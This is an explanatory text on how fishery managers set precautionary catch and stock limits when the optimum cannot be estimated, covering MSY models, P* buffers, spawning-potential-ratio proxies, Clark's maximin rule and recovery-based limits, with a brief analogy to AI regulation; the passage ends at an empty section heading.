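# Setting precautionary limits when the best level of risk cannot be estimated

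## Setting a limit without knowing the best level

A precautionary limit is a cap that a regulator sets cautiously because nobody can yet estimate the best level of the activity. Fishery managers set such limits on catches, conservation agencies on the number of dolphins that may die in nets, and toxicologists on the daily dose of a chemical. Legislators have recently begun to do something similar with AI. In each case the regulator is short of time as well as knowledge. A fishing season opens on a fixed date, and managers must announce a quota by then, whether or not they can tell from surveys and catch records which quota would be best. If they wait for better data, they are deciding to let the boats fish in the meantime.

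The *optimum* is the level that would bring the most benefit over the long run. A *target* is a state that managers aim for, and a *limit* is a state they try to avoid. A *proxy threshold*, or proxy, is a limit on something measurable, which managers use when they cannot reliably estimate the quantity that matters. Managers can miss a target in half of all years and still do well, provided the misses fall on both sides, but staying within a limit in some years does not make up for crossing it in others.

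*The politics, science and policy of reference points for resource management* (2013), a journal editorial, recounts how Canada's Atlantic groundfish managers treated a limit as a target in the 1990s. Scientists had recommended a cautious level of fishing, but the managers moved each year's allocation only halfway from its current level towards the recommended one. Under that formula, a fleet that began at twice the recommended level would fish at 1.5 times that level after one year and 1.25 times after two, and would never quite come down to it. The editorial argues that splitting the difference makes sense only for a target, and that repeatedly exceeding the limit contributed to the loss of numerous fisheries.

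### The simplest fishery model

A fish stock that nobody fishes grows until food or space runs short. The model that the biologist Milner Schaefer published in 1954 describes this with two numbers: r, the rate at which a small stock multiplies, and K, the size at which growth stops. K is therefore the same thing as B0, the size of the stock without fishing. If B is the present weight of the stock, the model gives its yearly surplus production as

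rB(1 − B/K)

Surplus production is the weight of fish that a fleet can take in a year while leaving the stock as large as before. It is small when B is small, because there are few fish to breed, and small again when B is close to K, because crowding slows growth. The slope of the curve, r(1 − 2B/K), is zero at B = K/2, so surplus production peaks at half the unfished stock. That stock size is BMSY, and the catch it supports is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that the stock can support indefinitely under constant conditions. In this model MSY equals rK/4. A stock with K of 100,000 tonnes and r of 0.4 could sustain a catch of at most 10,000 tonnes a year, from a standing stock of 50,000 tonnes.

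Managers also want to know how much production a smaller stock loses. If x is the stock as a fraction of BMSY, then B = xK/2. Substituting this into the formula and dividing by rK/4 gives x(2 − x), which is production as a share of MSY.

| Stock as a fraction of BMSY | Fraction of unfished stock | Arithmetic | Share of MSY | Who uses it as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 1.7 | 51% | Two international bodies for the North Atlantic, NAFO and ICES, for stocks they assess with this type of model |
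| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 × 1.6 | 64% | Canada, as a provisional default |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 1.5 | 75% | United States, as a minimum |

Each of these fractions serves as a limit reference point, the stock size below which managers judge the risk of serious, slowly reversible harm too high. *Technical Considerations for Stock Status and Limit Reference Points* (Barrett, Marentette and colleagues, 2024), a review for Canada's fisheries department, traces 0.3 to the view that losing half of the maximum production counts as impaired productivity. The American figure comes from a legal framework concerned with lost yield, while the Canadian policy is concerned with damage to the stock itself. The curve is smooth, with no kink at 0.3 or 0.5, so choosing among the fractions means judging how much lost production is too much.

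### Why the best stock size is hard to estimate

The Schaefer model always puts BMSY, the stock size that gives the highest sustainable yield, at half the unfished stock. In models that follow each age group separately, that fraction can vary, and it depends heavily on *steepness*, the share of unfished recruitment (the number of new young fish) that remains when the spawning stock is at 20% of its unfished size. If an unfished stock produces 100 million young fish a year, a fifth of the spawners would still produce 90 million at a steepness of 0.9, but only 30 million at a steepness of 0.3. A stock with high steepness withstands heavy fishing, and its yield peaks at a small stock size.

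Barrett and colleagues report that, under the most common recruitment curve, BMSY can be anywhere from less than a tenth of the unfished stock, when steepness is very high, to half of it, when steepness is very low. BMSY also depends on natural mortality (the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing) and selectivity (which ages the gear catches). For two groundfish species with high steepness, BMSY ranged from about 20% to 40% of the unfished stock, depending on how many eggs came from fish of ages that the fishery did not catch.

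An assessment model has to infer these quantities from the catches, ages and trends in surveys and landing records. To estimate steepness, it needs to compare how many young the stock produced when it was large and when it was small. *Technical Guidance for Estimating Status Determination Reference Points and their Proxies*, a draft by Methot, Karp and colleagues for the US fisheries service, cites work showing that without good data from both periods, the model either estimates steepness poorly or puts it at its upper bound of 1. A steepness of 1 would mean that recruitment does not fall at all as the spawners disappear, which is the most optimistic answer the curve permits. A stock that has always been large therefore provides almost no evidence of how it would fare when small. Managers need the limit before fishing has reduced the stock enough to provide that evidence.

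Even a long decline can be misleading, because the calculation assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the conditions behind the past data still hold. When spawners and recruits are both scarce, overfishing is a likely cause if the spawners declined first, but if recruitment declined first, ocean conditions may have changed and the old BMSY may no longer apply. Methot and colleagues recommend analysing both possibilities when it is unclear which is true.

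### How far to err on the cautious side

In the Schaefer model, fishing above the best rate reduces the long-run catch as much as fishing below it by the same amount, but it also leaves a smaller stock. Fishing at half the best rate and at one and a half times that rate both yield 75% of MSY in the long run, but the lower rate leaves the stock at 75% of its unfished size and the higher rate leaves it at 25%. At twice the best rate, the model stock dies out. Managers can correct underfishing the next season by raising the quota, whereas rebuilding a depleted stock requires years of smaller catches.

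Fishing below the rate that gives MSY lowers both the risk of overfishing and the expected yield, as Hart (2013) points out in a study of the sea scallop fishery off the US Atlantic coast. The loss of yield is small near the peak of the yield curve, where the curve is flat. A stock 20% above or below BMSY still produces 96% of the maximum.

Suppose that the estimate of the best catch comes with a probability distribution, and that each tonne of overshoot does nine times as much harm as each tonne of undershoot. Let p be the probability that the best catch is below the limit. Raising the limit by one tonne adds 9 units of harm with probability p and removes 1 unit with probability 1 − p. This reduces the expected harm as long as 9p is less than 1 − p, which means p is below 0.1. The best limit is therefore the 10th percentile of the distribution, where there is a one in ten chance that the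 limit is too high. More generally, if each tonne of overshoot does k times as much harm as each tonne of undershoot, the best limit has a probability of 1/(1 + k) of being too high. Equal harms give the median, and a ratio of 19 gives the 5th percentile.

The size of the resulting margin depends on the quality of the data. If the best estimate is 10,000 tonnes and the errors are normally distributed, the 10th percentile is about 7,400 tonnes with a standard deviation of 2,000 tonnes, but about 4,900 with a standard deviation of 4,000. The costs and the best estimate are the same in both cases, so a fleet that wants a larger quota under this rule has a reason to pay for a better survey. The derivation also assumes that damage is proportional to the overshoot, so the limit should be lower still where a large overshoot can cause a collapse.

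### The buffer in US catch limits

Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008), in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*, brought this way of thinking into American fisheries. They proposed that managers state openly what risk of overfishing they accept and derive the catch from that. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages federal fisheries off Washington, Oregon and California, uses a version of the method, described in its *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). Scientists first calculate the overfishing limit by multiplying the estimated stock by the fishing rate that should produce MSY, or by a cruder method where no assessment exists. They then assign a number, sigma, to the uncertainty in that limit. The Council chooses P\*, the probability that the permitted catch will exceed the true overfishing limit. Sigma and P\* together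 determine what percentage below the estimated limit the catch is set. At a P\* of 0.5 there is no cut, and the Council's management plan allows no P\* above 0.45.

For sablefish in 2027, the analysis gives an overfishing limit of 14,935 tonnes and a reduced catch of 13,964 tonnes, a cut of 6.5%. For Pacific cod, the cut is 40%, from 3,200 to 1,926 tonnes. A larger sigma or a lower P\* makes the cut larger.

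Under the percentile rule, a choice of P\* implies how much worse overshooting is than undershooting. A P\* of 0.45 is right if overshooting is about 1.2 times as bad, since 0.55 divided by 0.45 is about 1.2. A manager who thought overshooting was nine times as bad would choose 0.10. The Council's maximum of 0.45 therefore implies that overshooting is only slightly worse than undershooting, though the Council may choose a lower P\* or reduce the catch further for other reasons.

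In June 2026 the Pacific Fishery Management Council chose a catch limit for widow rockfish one tonne below the overfishing limit. Its *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28* gives the rule as "OFL – 1", which comes to 6,238 tonnes in each year. By the Council's own definitions, a buffer this small leaves the chance of overfishing close to one half. The Council's advisory panel had argued in *Supplemental GAP Report 1* (2026) that even this catch meant a drop of 40% from 2026 to 2027, with devastating long-term effects on fishermen, processors and markets. The formula has no term for this financial hardship. The Council's limits need federal approval, and NOAA Fisheries' *Amendment 38 to the Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery Management Plan* presents those for 2027–28 as a proposed rule.

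### When there is no distribution to work from

The percentile rule and the P\* method both start from a probability distribution, but often no reliable one exists. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientists use default values of sigma, graded by how much data a stock has, as minimums. They had no new assessment of Pacific sardine for 2026–27, so they carried over the previous year's overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes and assigned a sigma of 2.0 based on the stock's category, according to the council's *PFMC Decision Document* (2026). This is sensible, but the resulting "probability of overfishing" is largely a judgement expressed as a number. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) uses P\* at three levels of its control rule and has a separate, catch-based rule for stocks whose uncertainty would be "very difficult (or impossible)" to characterise fully.

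The difficulty grows with the harm an overshoot would do, because the rule then requires a lower percentile, and observations are scarcest in the tail of the distribution. Two competent analysts can agree on the best estimate of a stock and still give estimates of its first percentile that differ several-fold.

Under US federal guidelines, the councils should adopt reasonable proxies when the data are insufficient to estimate MSY directly. Methot and colleagues consider that a proxy may be more credible than an unreliable estimate for the stock itself. Some analysts keep the full model and fix steepness at an assumed value. Methot and colleagues advise against this because the assumed value determines the answer in advance, much as a proxy would, but less transparently and with a false sense of precision.

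A common proxy sets BMSY at 40% of the unfished stock. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 147 stocks in which the average ratio was 0.40, although the averages for different groups of fish ranged from 0.26 to 0.46. They also cite a study which found that a proxy of 35 to 40% minimized the potential loss of yield across a range of uncertainties. The 40% proxy therefore works tolerably well across many possible stocks, but it may be some distance from the true value for any particular one. Other proxies are based on the expected lifetime spawning of a young fish (the spawning potential ratio) or on the lowest size from which a stock has been observed to recover (Brecover).

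Multiplying one proxy by another can also produce a very low limit. New Zealand's guidance puts BMSY at 25% of the unfished stock for highly productive species and 40% for species of low productivity. Applying Canada's default limit of 0.4 BMSY to these values gives a limit between 10% and 16% of the unfished stock. Barrett and colleagues doubt that such low levels avoid serious harm, and Australia accepts no limit below 20%. New Zealand's policy guards against this problem by triggering a rebuilding plan at 20% of the unfished stock or half of BMSY, whichever is higher.

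### The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement

The duty to act on such provisional numbers entered international law through a United Nations agreement on fish stocks that straddle national boundaries or migrate long distances. States adopted it on 4 August 1995, and it came into force on 11 December 2001, according to i-law's *Conservation of Fish Stocks Agreement, 1995*. Article 6 requires states to be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate, and forbids them to use a lack of scientific information as a reason for postponing measures (United Nations, 1995).

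Annex II sets out a procedure for this. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin traces it to a working group that the conference set up in spring 1994 and to technical papers from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The annex distinguishes limits from targets. Managers must keep the risk of exceeding a limit "very low" and must not exceed a target "on average". Where information is poor or absent, states must set provisional reference points, which they may borrow from similar, better-known stocks. They must then monitor the fishery more closely so that they can revise these points as information improves.

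The annex also changed the role of MSY, which managers had traditionally treated as a target. It makes the fishing rate that produces MSY a minimum standard for limits, so managers have to stay at or below that rate. Because they can only estimate it, they have to aim lower to be confident of staying below it. The American ceiling of 0.45 on P\* would be hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk of crossing a limit, though the Agreement does not cover stocks that live entirely within one country's waters. The Agreement also does not put a number on "very low" or specify how similar a better-known stock has to be before managers can use its reference points for another.

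AI regulators face the same kind of problem. They must set limits on AI systems, but there is no record of the worst possible harms from which to estimate an acceptable level of risk. They too can measure proxies, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, and must decide how cautiously to set limits on them.

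## The 40% spawning rule in fisheries

Fishery managers who cannot estimate the best fishing rate often set the limit at the rate where the average young fish can expect to spawn 40% as much over its life as it would without fishing. Calculating this rate requires growth, maturity and death rates, but not the relationship between the number of spawners and the number of young fish, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* (Methot, Karp and colleagues, 2025), the final US guidance, lists over 140 American stocks whose fishing limit is based on a percentage of this kind. Assessment models estimate steepness, which describes the relationship between spawners and young fish, for only 14 stocks, and analysts give it a fixed value for another 35.

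### The spawning potential ratio

The *spawning potential ratio* (SPR) is the lifetime spawning expected of a young fish under a given fishing rate, as a share of what it would be without fishing. Gabriel and Mace explain in *A Review of Biological Reference Points* that an analyst calculates it by following a group of fish of the same age through life, using the death rate, maturity and weight at each age.

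This example uses an invented fish that lives for four years. One-year-olds do not spawn, and they slip through the nets. The fish weighs 1 kg at age two, 2 kg at three and 4 kg at four, and spawns once at each of those ages. Half of the survivors die of natural causes between one birthday and the next. Just before each spawning season, boats catch 40% of all fish aged two and over. The table tracks 1,000 of these fish from age one.

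| Age | Weight of each fish | Spawners without fishing | Their total weight | Spawners with fishing | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 kg | 500 | 500 kg | 300 | 300 kg |
| 3 | 2 kg | 250 | 500 kg | 90 | 180 kg |
| 4 | 4 kg | 125 | 500 kg | 27 | 108 kg |
| Total | | | 1,500 kg | | 588 kg |

Of the 500 fish that reach age two, the boats take 200 and the other 300 spawn. Natural causes then kill half of the 300, the boats take 60 of the remaining 150, and 90 spawn at age three. The SPR is 588 divided by 1,500, or 39%. If s is the share of fish that escape the boats each year, the SPR of this fish is (s + s² + s³)/3. Catching 20% a year gives an SPR of 65%, and catching 60% gives 21%.

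The fishing rate that produces a given SPR depends on which ages the gear catches. If the fleet also took 40% of the one-year-olds, the SPR would fall to 24%, and the fleet would have to lower its rate to about 28% a year to bring the SPR back to 39%. A 40% rule therefore allows a fleet to fish at a higher rate if it avoids catching young fish.

Managers used to rely more on yield per recruit, the weight of catch that an average young fish provides over its life. Following this measure would be disastrous for the invented fish, because catching every fish at age two would yield 500 kg from the 1,000 young fish, compared with 392 kg at a 40% catch rate, but would leave no spawners. Methot and colleagues consider the rate that maximises yield per recruit a poor proxy for any stock, because it ignores reproduction.

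Gabriel and Mace point out that the usual SPR calculation treats every kilogram of spawning fish as equally productive, whether the fish are old or young and spawning for the first time. It also assumes that growth and death rates stay the same however crowded the stock is, and the calculated spawning will happen only if the assumed rates hold for the fish's whole life.

### From the ratio to the size of the stock

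An SPR of 40% does not mean a stock at 40% of its unfished size. SPR describes one average young fish, and a stock with fewer spawners usually produces fewer young. The Beverton–Holt curve, the most common description of this link, rises steeply at first and then levels off. If x is the spawning stock as a fraction of its unfished size and h is the steepness, the curve gives recruitment as a fraction of its unfished level:

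4hx / (1 − h + (5h − 1)x)

At x = 0.2 this expression equals h, as the definition of steepness requires. In a steady state, x must also equal the SPR multiplied by that recruitment fraction. Solving the two conditions together gives the size at which the stock settles:

x = (4h × SPR − (1 − h)) / (5h − 1)

At an SPR of 39%, a stock with a steepness of 0.8 settles at 35% of its unfished size, and one with a steepness of 0.5 settles at 19%. When the SPR is below (1 − h)/4h, the formula gives a negative stock size, which means the spawners do not replace themselves and the stock dies out. That threshold is 6% at a steepness of 0.8, 25% at 0.5 and 58% at 0.3. A manager who picks a single percentage without knowing the steepness may therefore set a fishing rate that is mild for some stocks but would wipe out others.

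### Clark's maximin rate

In the early 1990s, American fisheries scientists were looking for one percentage that would suit most stocks. Methot and colleagues recount that Goodyear recommended 20% in 1990, while Mace and Sissenwine suggested 30% for most stocks in 1993 and thought 20% was sustainable only for the most resilient. The biologist William Clark published a study in 1991 that treated the choice as a decision under uncertainty.

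Clark simulated a wide range of life histories typical of groundfish, which live near the seabed, and combined them with various Beverton–Holt and Ricker curves. In a Ricker curve, recruitment peaks at an intermediate stock size and falls when spawners are very abundant, for instance because adults eat the young. Each combination has its own MSY, and each fishing rate yields some share of it. Clark looked for the rate whose smallest share across all the curves was as high as possible, a criterion known as *maximin*, without trying to decide which curve was correct.

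Suppose the invented fish has a Beverton–Holt curve whose steepness could be 0.8, 0.65 or 0.5, and managers are choosing among three catch rates. The long-run yield is the catch per young fish multiplied by the number of young. The table shows this yield as a share of the MSY for that steepness.

| | Catch 60% a year (SPR 21%) | Catch 40% a year (SPR 39%) | Catch 20% a year (SPR 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
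| High productivity (steepness 0.8) | 95% | 96% | 64% |
| Medium productivity (0.65) | 64% | 100% | 75% |
| Low productivity (0.5) | 0% | 85% | 89% |
| Worst case | 0% | 85% | 64% |

The maximin choice is the 40% catch rate, because its worst result is 85% of MSY. The 60% rate would do nearly as well for the most productive stock but would wipe out the least productive one, which needs an SPR above 25% to survive. The 20% rate is safe for all three stocks but gives up more than a third of the yield if productivity is high. Of all possible rates, the best by this rule is a catch of about 37% a year, which gives an SPR of 43% and a worst case of 93% of MSY.

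For real groundfish, Clark arrived at an SPR of about 35%, which would usually secure at least 75% of MSY, a level the literature calls "pretty good yield". He included Ricker curves, which generally favour heavier fishing than Beverton–Holt curves and so tend to lower the SPR that a maximin rule selects. Methot and colleagues note that few biological mechanisms support the Ricker shape outside salmon, and most assessments now use Beverton–Holt.

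The result also depends on measuring yield as a share of each stock's own MSY. Suppose managers measure yield in kilograms instead, and each of the three stocks produces 1,000 young a year when unfished. The lowest yield is then about 189 kg at the 40% catch rate and 200 kg at the 20% rate, so maximin switches to the lower rate. In kilograms, the least productive stock is nearly always the worst case, so maximin chooses the rate that is best for that stock. Clark's measure treats losing a quarter of a large potential catch as being as bad as losing a quarter of a small one. That is reasonable for an agency that must set one default for many stocks, but a community that depends on a single poor stock might object.

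### Variable recruitment and the move to 40%

The 1991 study assumed that a stock of a given size always produced the same number of young. Real recruitment varies widely from year to year, and Clark added this variation in a second study in 1993. He concluded that an SPR of 40% was a better default when good and bad years tended to come in runs, because it gave more protection against the stock falling below 20% of its unfished size, a level biologists generally regard as worrying. Mace supported the same figure in 1994.

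Older fish can make up for one year of poor recruitment but not for several in a row. The spawning stock of the invented fish has only three age groups, so if recruitment drops to half its average for three consecutive years, the spawning stock halves too. A stock that had settled at 35% of its unfished size then falls below 18%. If one year in four is that bad and the years are independent, the chance that any given three consecutive years are all bad is about 1.6%. If each bad year has a 70% chance of being followed by another, the chance rises to about 12%.

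In 1991 Clark was protecting the long-run average yield, which changes little when the fishing rate changes slightly. The 1993 revision also guards against the stock falling too far in its worst years, so it combines a rule for yield with a floor for stock size. The extra five points of SPR would lower the invented fish's permitted catch rate modestly, from about 44% to 39% a year.

### Pacific rockfish

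The default failed on the US West Coast, where the fleet caught dozens of species of rockfish. Some species live for more than a century and take many years to mature. By 2002 the US government had declared seven West Coast rockfish stocks overfished, including canary and yelloweye.

Martin Dorn (2002) combined the records of spawners and recruits for West Coast rockfish in a meta-analysis, which uses data from better-known stocks to improve estimates for related stocks with weak data. The evidence pointed to low productivity, meaning that recruitment dropped sharply as spawners declined. Methot and colleagues cite Dorn, a 2002 paper by Clark and a later study for the finding that such stocks need an SPR between 40% and 70% under a realistic range of spawner-recruit curves. Clark also reconsidered his own default, an SPR of 40%, which could leave only a fifth to a third of the unfished stock,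 and less if the stock was unproductive. Keeping 40 to 50% of the unfished stock would require an SPR of 50 to 60%.

Adding an unproductive stock to the maximin table shows why the default had to change. With a steepness of 0.4, the invented fish would yield 99% of MSY at a catch rate of 20% a year, 16% at a rate of 40%, and nothing at a rate of 60%. The 40% rate previously had the highest worst-case yield in the table, at 85% of MSY, but its worst case is now 16%. Among all possible rates, a catch of 30% a year now has the highest worst-case yield, and it gives an SPR of 51%.

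The Pacific Fishery Management Council moved to an SPR of 50% for rockfish around 2000 and now uses 45% as its general figure for groundfish. For a long-lived fish that loses only 5% of its number to natural causes each year and spawns the same amount every year from the age at which boats can catch it, an SPR of 35% permits an annual catch of about 8.5%, 40% permits 7.0%, and 50% permits 4.8%. Moving from 40% to 50% lowers the catch rate by nearly a third. The long-run loss of catch may be small, though. If the invented four-year fish really has a steepness of 0.65, an SPR of 51% still yields 94% of MSY.

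It is still hard to establish how unproductive rockfish are. Poor ocean conditions can look like low steepness, and Methot and colleagues say that analysts still need better methods for telling the two apart. They also cite a worldwide analysis by Thorson (2020), which predicts steepness from a species' life history and taxonomy, with typical values between 0.63 and 0.76. If most rockfish belong in that range, the 50% rule is a precaution they did not strictly need, and it would reduce yield by a few per cent. Keeping the old rule would lose most of the yield if steepness is near 0.4.

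### Holding the stock at a share of its unfished size

Managers can also aim for a stock size directly. Barrett and colleagues cite a BMSY proxy of 35 to 40% of B0 as minimising the potential loss of yield. This proxy comes from a study by André Punt and colleagues (2014).

Misjudging steepness does much less harm when the target is a fixed stock size than when it is a fixed fishing rate. For five possible values of the invented fish's steepness, the next table compares a fleet that always catches 40% a year with one that adjusts its catch until the stock settles at 40% of its unfished size.

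| Steepness | Share of MSY if boats always catch 40% a year | Share of MSY if the stock is at 40% of B0 | Yearly catch rate that holds it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 92% | 36% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 99% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 100% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 99% | 14% |

At the fixed stock size, the yield stays at or above 92% of MSY, even at steepness values far outside the range that produced the 40% catch rate. The best stock size for this fish varies much less with steepness than the best fishing rate does, and the yield curve is flat near its peak. A manager who can see the stock shrinking below 40% and cut the catch accordingly does not need to know the steepness in advance.

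The catch rate in the last column, however, differs by a factor of more than two, and the manager has to find it by watching the stock. This requires good estimates of both the present stock and the unfished one. Methot and colleagues explain that such estimates are more common on the West Coast and in Alaska, where data collection began before fishing had greatly reduced the stocks, than in New England, where fishing has a long history. Only two American councils currently base a BMSY proxy on B0. The Pacific council uses 40% for most groundfish and 25% for flatfish, and the Mid-Atlantic council uses 50% for the ocean quahog, a clam. Elsewhere, analysts often estimate BMSY by multiplying average recruitment by the spawning expected per young fish, or they record it as unknown. Managers with a long enough record can also base a lower limit on the stock's history.

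### Percentages by productivity class

Because stocks differ, agencies set a separate percentage for each productivity class. US guidance did this in 1998 (Restrepo et al.), recommending 50 to 60% for rockfish and for most sharks and rays. New Zealand's guidance pairs a fishing rate with a stock size.

| Productivity | US guidance of 1998: SPR | New Zealand: SPR | New Zealand: BMSY as a share of B0 |
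|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Medium or average | 35% | 40% | 35% |
| Low (in the US, low to moderate) | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Very low | 50–60% | 50% or more | 45% or more |

With a table like this, managers need only decide which class a stock belongs to, which is easier than estimating its exact steepness. Growth, age at maturity and lifespan help them decide, and biologists can observe these traits without waiting for fishing to deplete the stock. But the traits are only indirect evidence of steepness, so managers may put a stock in the wrong class and give it the wrong rate.

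The pairs in New Zealand's columns also depend on an unstated assumption about steepness. Under a Beverton–Holt curve, an SPR of 40% leads to a stock at 35% of B0 only if steepness is about 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.79 for the high class, 0.75 for the low class and 0.73 for the very low class at its minimum values. So a very unproductive stock would reach the size in the table only if its recruitment were nearly as resilient as that of a highly productive one. If its steepness were 0.4, fishing at an SPR of 50% would leave it at 20% of B0, less than half the intended size. Managers would eventually find the error by comparing the stock with the stock-size column, provided that they monitor the stock and respond. Methot and colleagues therefore advise managers to use the same reasoning about productivity when choosing both proxies.

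American practice varies by region as well as by biology. Southeastern fisheries mostly use an SPR of 30%, while the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic mostly use 40%. In Alaska the overfishing limit corresponds to 35% and the permitted catch to 40%, which leaves a buffer between them. Across American plans the percentages range from 20% to 60%, with red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico at 26% and spiny dogfish, a small shark, at 60%. Among flatfish, the percentage is 30% on the Pacific coast, 35% for Alaska plaice, and 40% for American plaice off New England. Differences in growth and in the ages of the fish caught might justify some of this spread, but many plans adopted their percentages more than 20 years ago.

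The national guidance became less prescriptive between the draft and the final version. In the draft, Methot and colleagues recommended a default SPR of 40 to 45% and saw little justification for anything below 30%. In the final version, they advise against using a single percentage for all stocks. They keep 40 to 45% only as a possible starting point for certain simplified models, and they say that values below 30% give less protection to a stock's reproductive potential. They suggest that councils use *management strategy evaluation* to test a proxy before changing it. This method simulates the whole cycle of surveys, assessments, catch limits and fishing for many possible versions of the stock.

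### Who decides which cases count

Clark's method guarantees a tolerable result only for the curves in the set, and choosing the set is a matter of judgement. If the steepness considered for the invented fish ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, the maximin SPR is 43%, which guarantees at least 93% of MSY. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.4 raises the SPR to 51% and reduces the guaranteed yield to 84% of MSY. With a lowest value of 0.3, the SPR is 65% and the guaranteed yield is 64% of MSY. As the lowest value approaches 0.2, where recruitment falls in exact proportion to the spawners and the stock has no surplus to catch, the SPR approaches 100%, which means no fishing. The maximin criterion gives no lower limit for the range, so somebody has to decide whether a steepness of, say, 0.3 is too unlikely to consider, and that decision largely determines the recommended SPR.

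Assigning probabilities to the stocks would reduce this dependence. Suppose that a manager thinks the three stocks in the first comparison equally likely, gives a small probability to the fourth, with its steepness of 0.4, and wants the highest average share of MSY. This manager would choose a catch rate of 40% over one of 20% until the probability of the fourth stock exceeded about one in six. A maximin manager would switch to 20% as soon as they considered the fourth stock possible. Averaging is less sensitive to an extreme case, but it requires probabilities that managers lack when they resort to a proxy, and it allows a near-collapse in one case if the other cases do well enough.

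Methot and colleagues write that a council adopting a percentage borrowed from other stocks also makes an implicit assumption, that its own stock's unknown recruitment curve resembles the curves behind the proxy. For the invented fish, an SPR of 40% is the best choice only if steepness is about 0.65. If steepness is 0.5, the best choice is 52%. Analysts can calculate the steepness that any percentage implies. Methot and colleagues recommend doing so whenever an assessment model makes its own assumption about steepness, because the two assumptions can contradict each other. SPR proxies are also sensitive to the natural death rate, which is uncertain. Barrett and colleagues list this sensitivity as a drawback that remains even after managers have settled on a percentage.

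Managers can correct a badly chosen rate if they watch how the stock responds. Methot and colleagues suggest fishing at the proxy rate for several years and then checking whether the stock has moved in the expected direction. If recruitment is steady, one generation should be long enough to see a response. A generation is about three years for the invented fish but can be decades for a rockfish, so managers wait longest for evidence about the stocks most likely to need a stricter rule.

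The assessment model can also hide the failure. Analysts who use an SPR proxy often leave the recruitment curve out of the model and treat each year's recruitment as a random deviation from a constant average. If the model penalises large deviations too heavily, it pulls its recruitment estimates back towards that average, even when recruitment is declining along with the spawners. Methot and colleagues therefore advise keeping the penalty light. They also advise analysts to consider estimating the curve directly if recruitment declines after the spawning stock does.

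## The lowest population from which recovery has been seen

Managers who set a fishing rate still need to know how small the stock can safely become. When they cannot estimate BMSY or B0 well enough, they can look at the stock's history. A stock that once fell to 40,000 tonnes and then rebuilt can evidently survive at that size, at least under the conditions of that time, but nobody knows what it would do at 20,000. Canadian scientists call the lowest size from which a stock has recovered *Brecover*. Using it as the limit keeps the stock within the range of sizes from which it has recovered before.

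Under Canadian policy, limits are meant to prevent serious harm to the stock. In *Operationalizing Thresholds to Serious Harm*, Marentette, Barrett and colleagues (2026) define serious harm to include stock sizes at which population dynamics are poorly understood. Under that definition, a manager can set the limit at Brecover without showing that falling below it would damage the stock. Marentette and colleagues add that the risk of serious harm may be hard to estimate precisely until the harm has occurred, when it may be too late to undo it.

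The method also needs few assumptions. An analyst can apply it to a series of survey catches without converting them into tonnes or estimating steepness, and people in the fishery can follow the reasoning.

### Brecover, Bloss and Sgen

*Bloss* is the smallest stock size on record, whether or not a recovery followed. Official documents often do not distinguish it from Brecover. The Mediterranean fisheries commission, GFCM (2014), proposed a limit for small pelagic fish at the lowest stock size with a confirmed recovery, and called it Bloss. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on North Atlantic fisheries, does the same for a whiting stock off Ireland. ICES (2025) labels the limit of 36,571 tonnes Bloss but defines it as the 2008 low, from which the stock recovered.

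*Sgen* is a limit for salmon, which in the Pacific spawn once and die. It is the number of spawners that, without fishing, would produce enough offspring in one generation to reach SMSY, the number of spawners that gives MSY. Analysts calculate Sgen from a fitted curve, whereas Brecover and Bloss come from the stock's observed history. Suppose that S spawners produce αS/(1 + βS) returning offspring. Here α is the number of offspring per spawner when spawners are scarce, and β determines how quickly crowding reduces it. For this curve, SMSY is (√α − 1)/β. Setting the number of offspring equal to SMSY and solving for S gives Sgen as a share of SMSY:

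1 / (α − √α + 1)

Sgen is a third of SMSY if α is 4 and a seventh if α is 9. With α at 4 and β at 1/10,000, SMSY is 10,000 spawners and Sgen is about 3,300.

### Which stocks and which years

Barrett and colleagues consider a limit based on the lowest observed size appropriate for stocks that depend on occasional very large year classes (a year class is all the fish born in one year), and for stocks whose recruitment shows no sign of having suffered at low sizes. It does not suit a stock whose size has barely varied, or one whose recruitment rises with its size, because poor recruitment at the low end is already evidence of harm. Analysts should not take the limit from recent years if the stock is declining, because each new low would become the new limit.

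Analysts must also decide what counts as a recovery, and Barrett and colleagues report that no consistent practice has emerged. One definition requires the stock to return to a level that can produce MSY. Proposed time limits include one and two generations. Some look for a large year class instead, and set the limit at the smallest spawning stock that produced one. "Large" may mean above the median or in the top fifth of the record, or experts may decide case by case.

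ICES has a more formal procedure, which Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022) describe in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)*. Analysts decide whether to use the whole record or only part of it, and then plot recruitment against spawning stock. They assign the stock to one of six types, and the type determines how they set the limit. These are the main patterns:

| What the record shows | How ICES sets the limit |
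|---|---|
| Occasional very large year classes | Lowest spawning stock that produced a large year class |
| Recruitment falls below a clear breakpoint | The breakpoint |
| Recruitment keeps rising with stock size | No clearly defined limit, and methods disagree |
| No pattern, although stock size has varied widely | Bloss |
| No pattern, and stock size has varied little | No direct limit, but Bloss serves as a higher, precautionary level |

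For the pattern in the last row, analysts can treat Bloss, the lowest stock size on record, as the precautionary level and calculate the limit from it. ICES usually sets the precautionary level at 1.4 times the limit, so the limit would be about 71% of Bloss, a size at which the stock has never been observed.

*Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)* (Lordan, Orio and colleagues, 2022), the report of a follow-up meeting, reports how often analysts chose each basis for the limit. Of 79 stocks, 32 had a limit at Bloss and another 10 had one derived from it. For 16 stocks of several types, analysts used the lowest size at which recruitment had been good. Lordan and colleagues consider this closer to what the limit is supposed to mean, although the guidelines did not provide for it.

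### Two definitions of recovery

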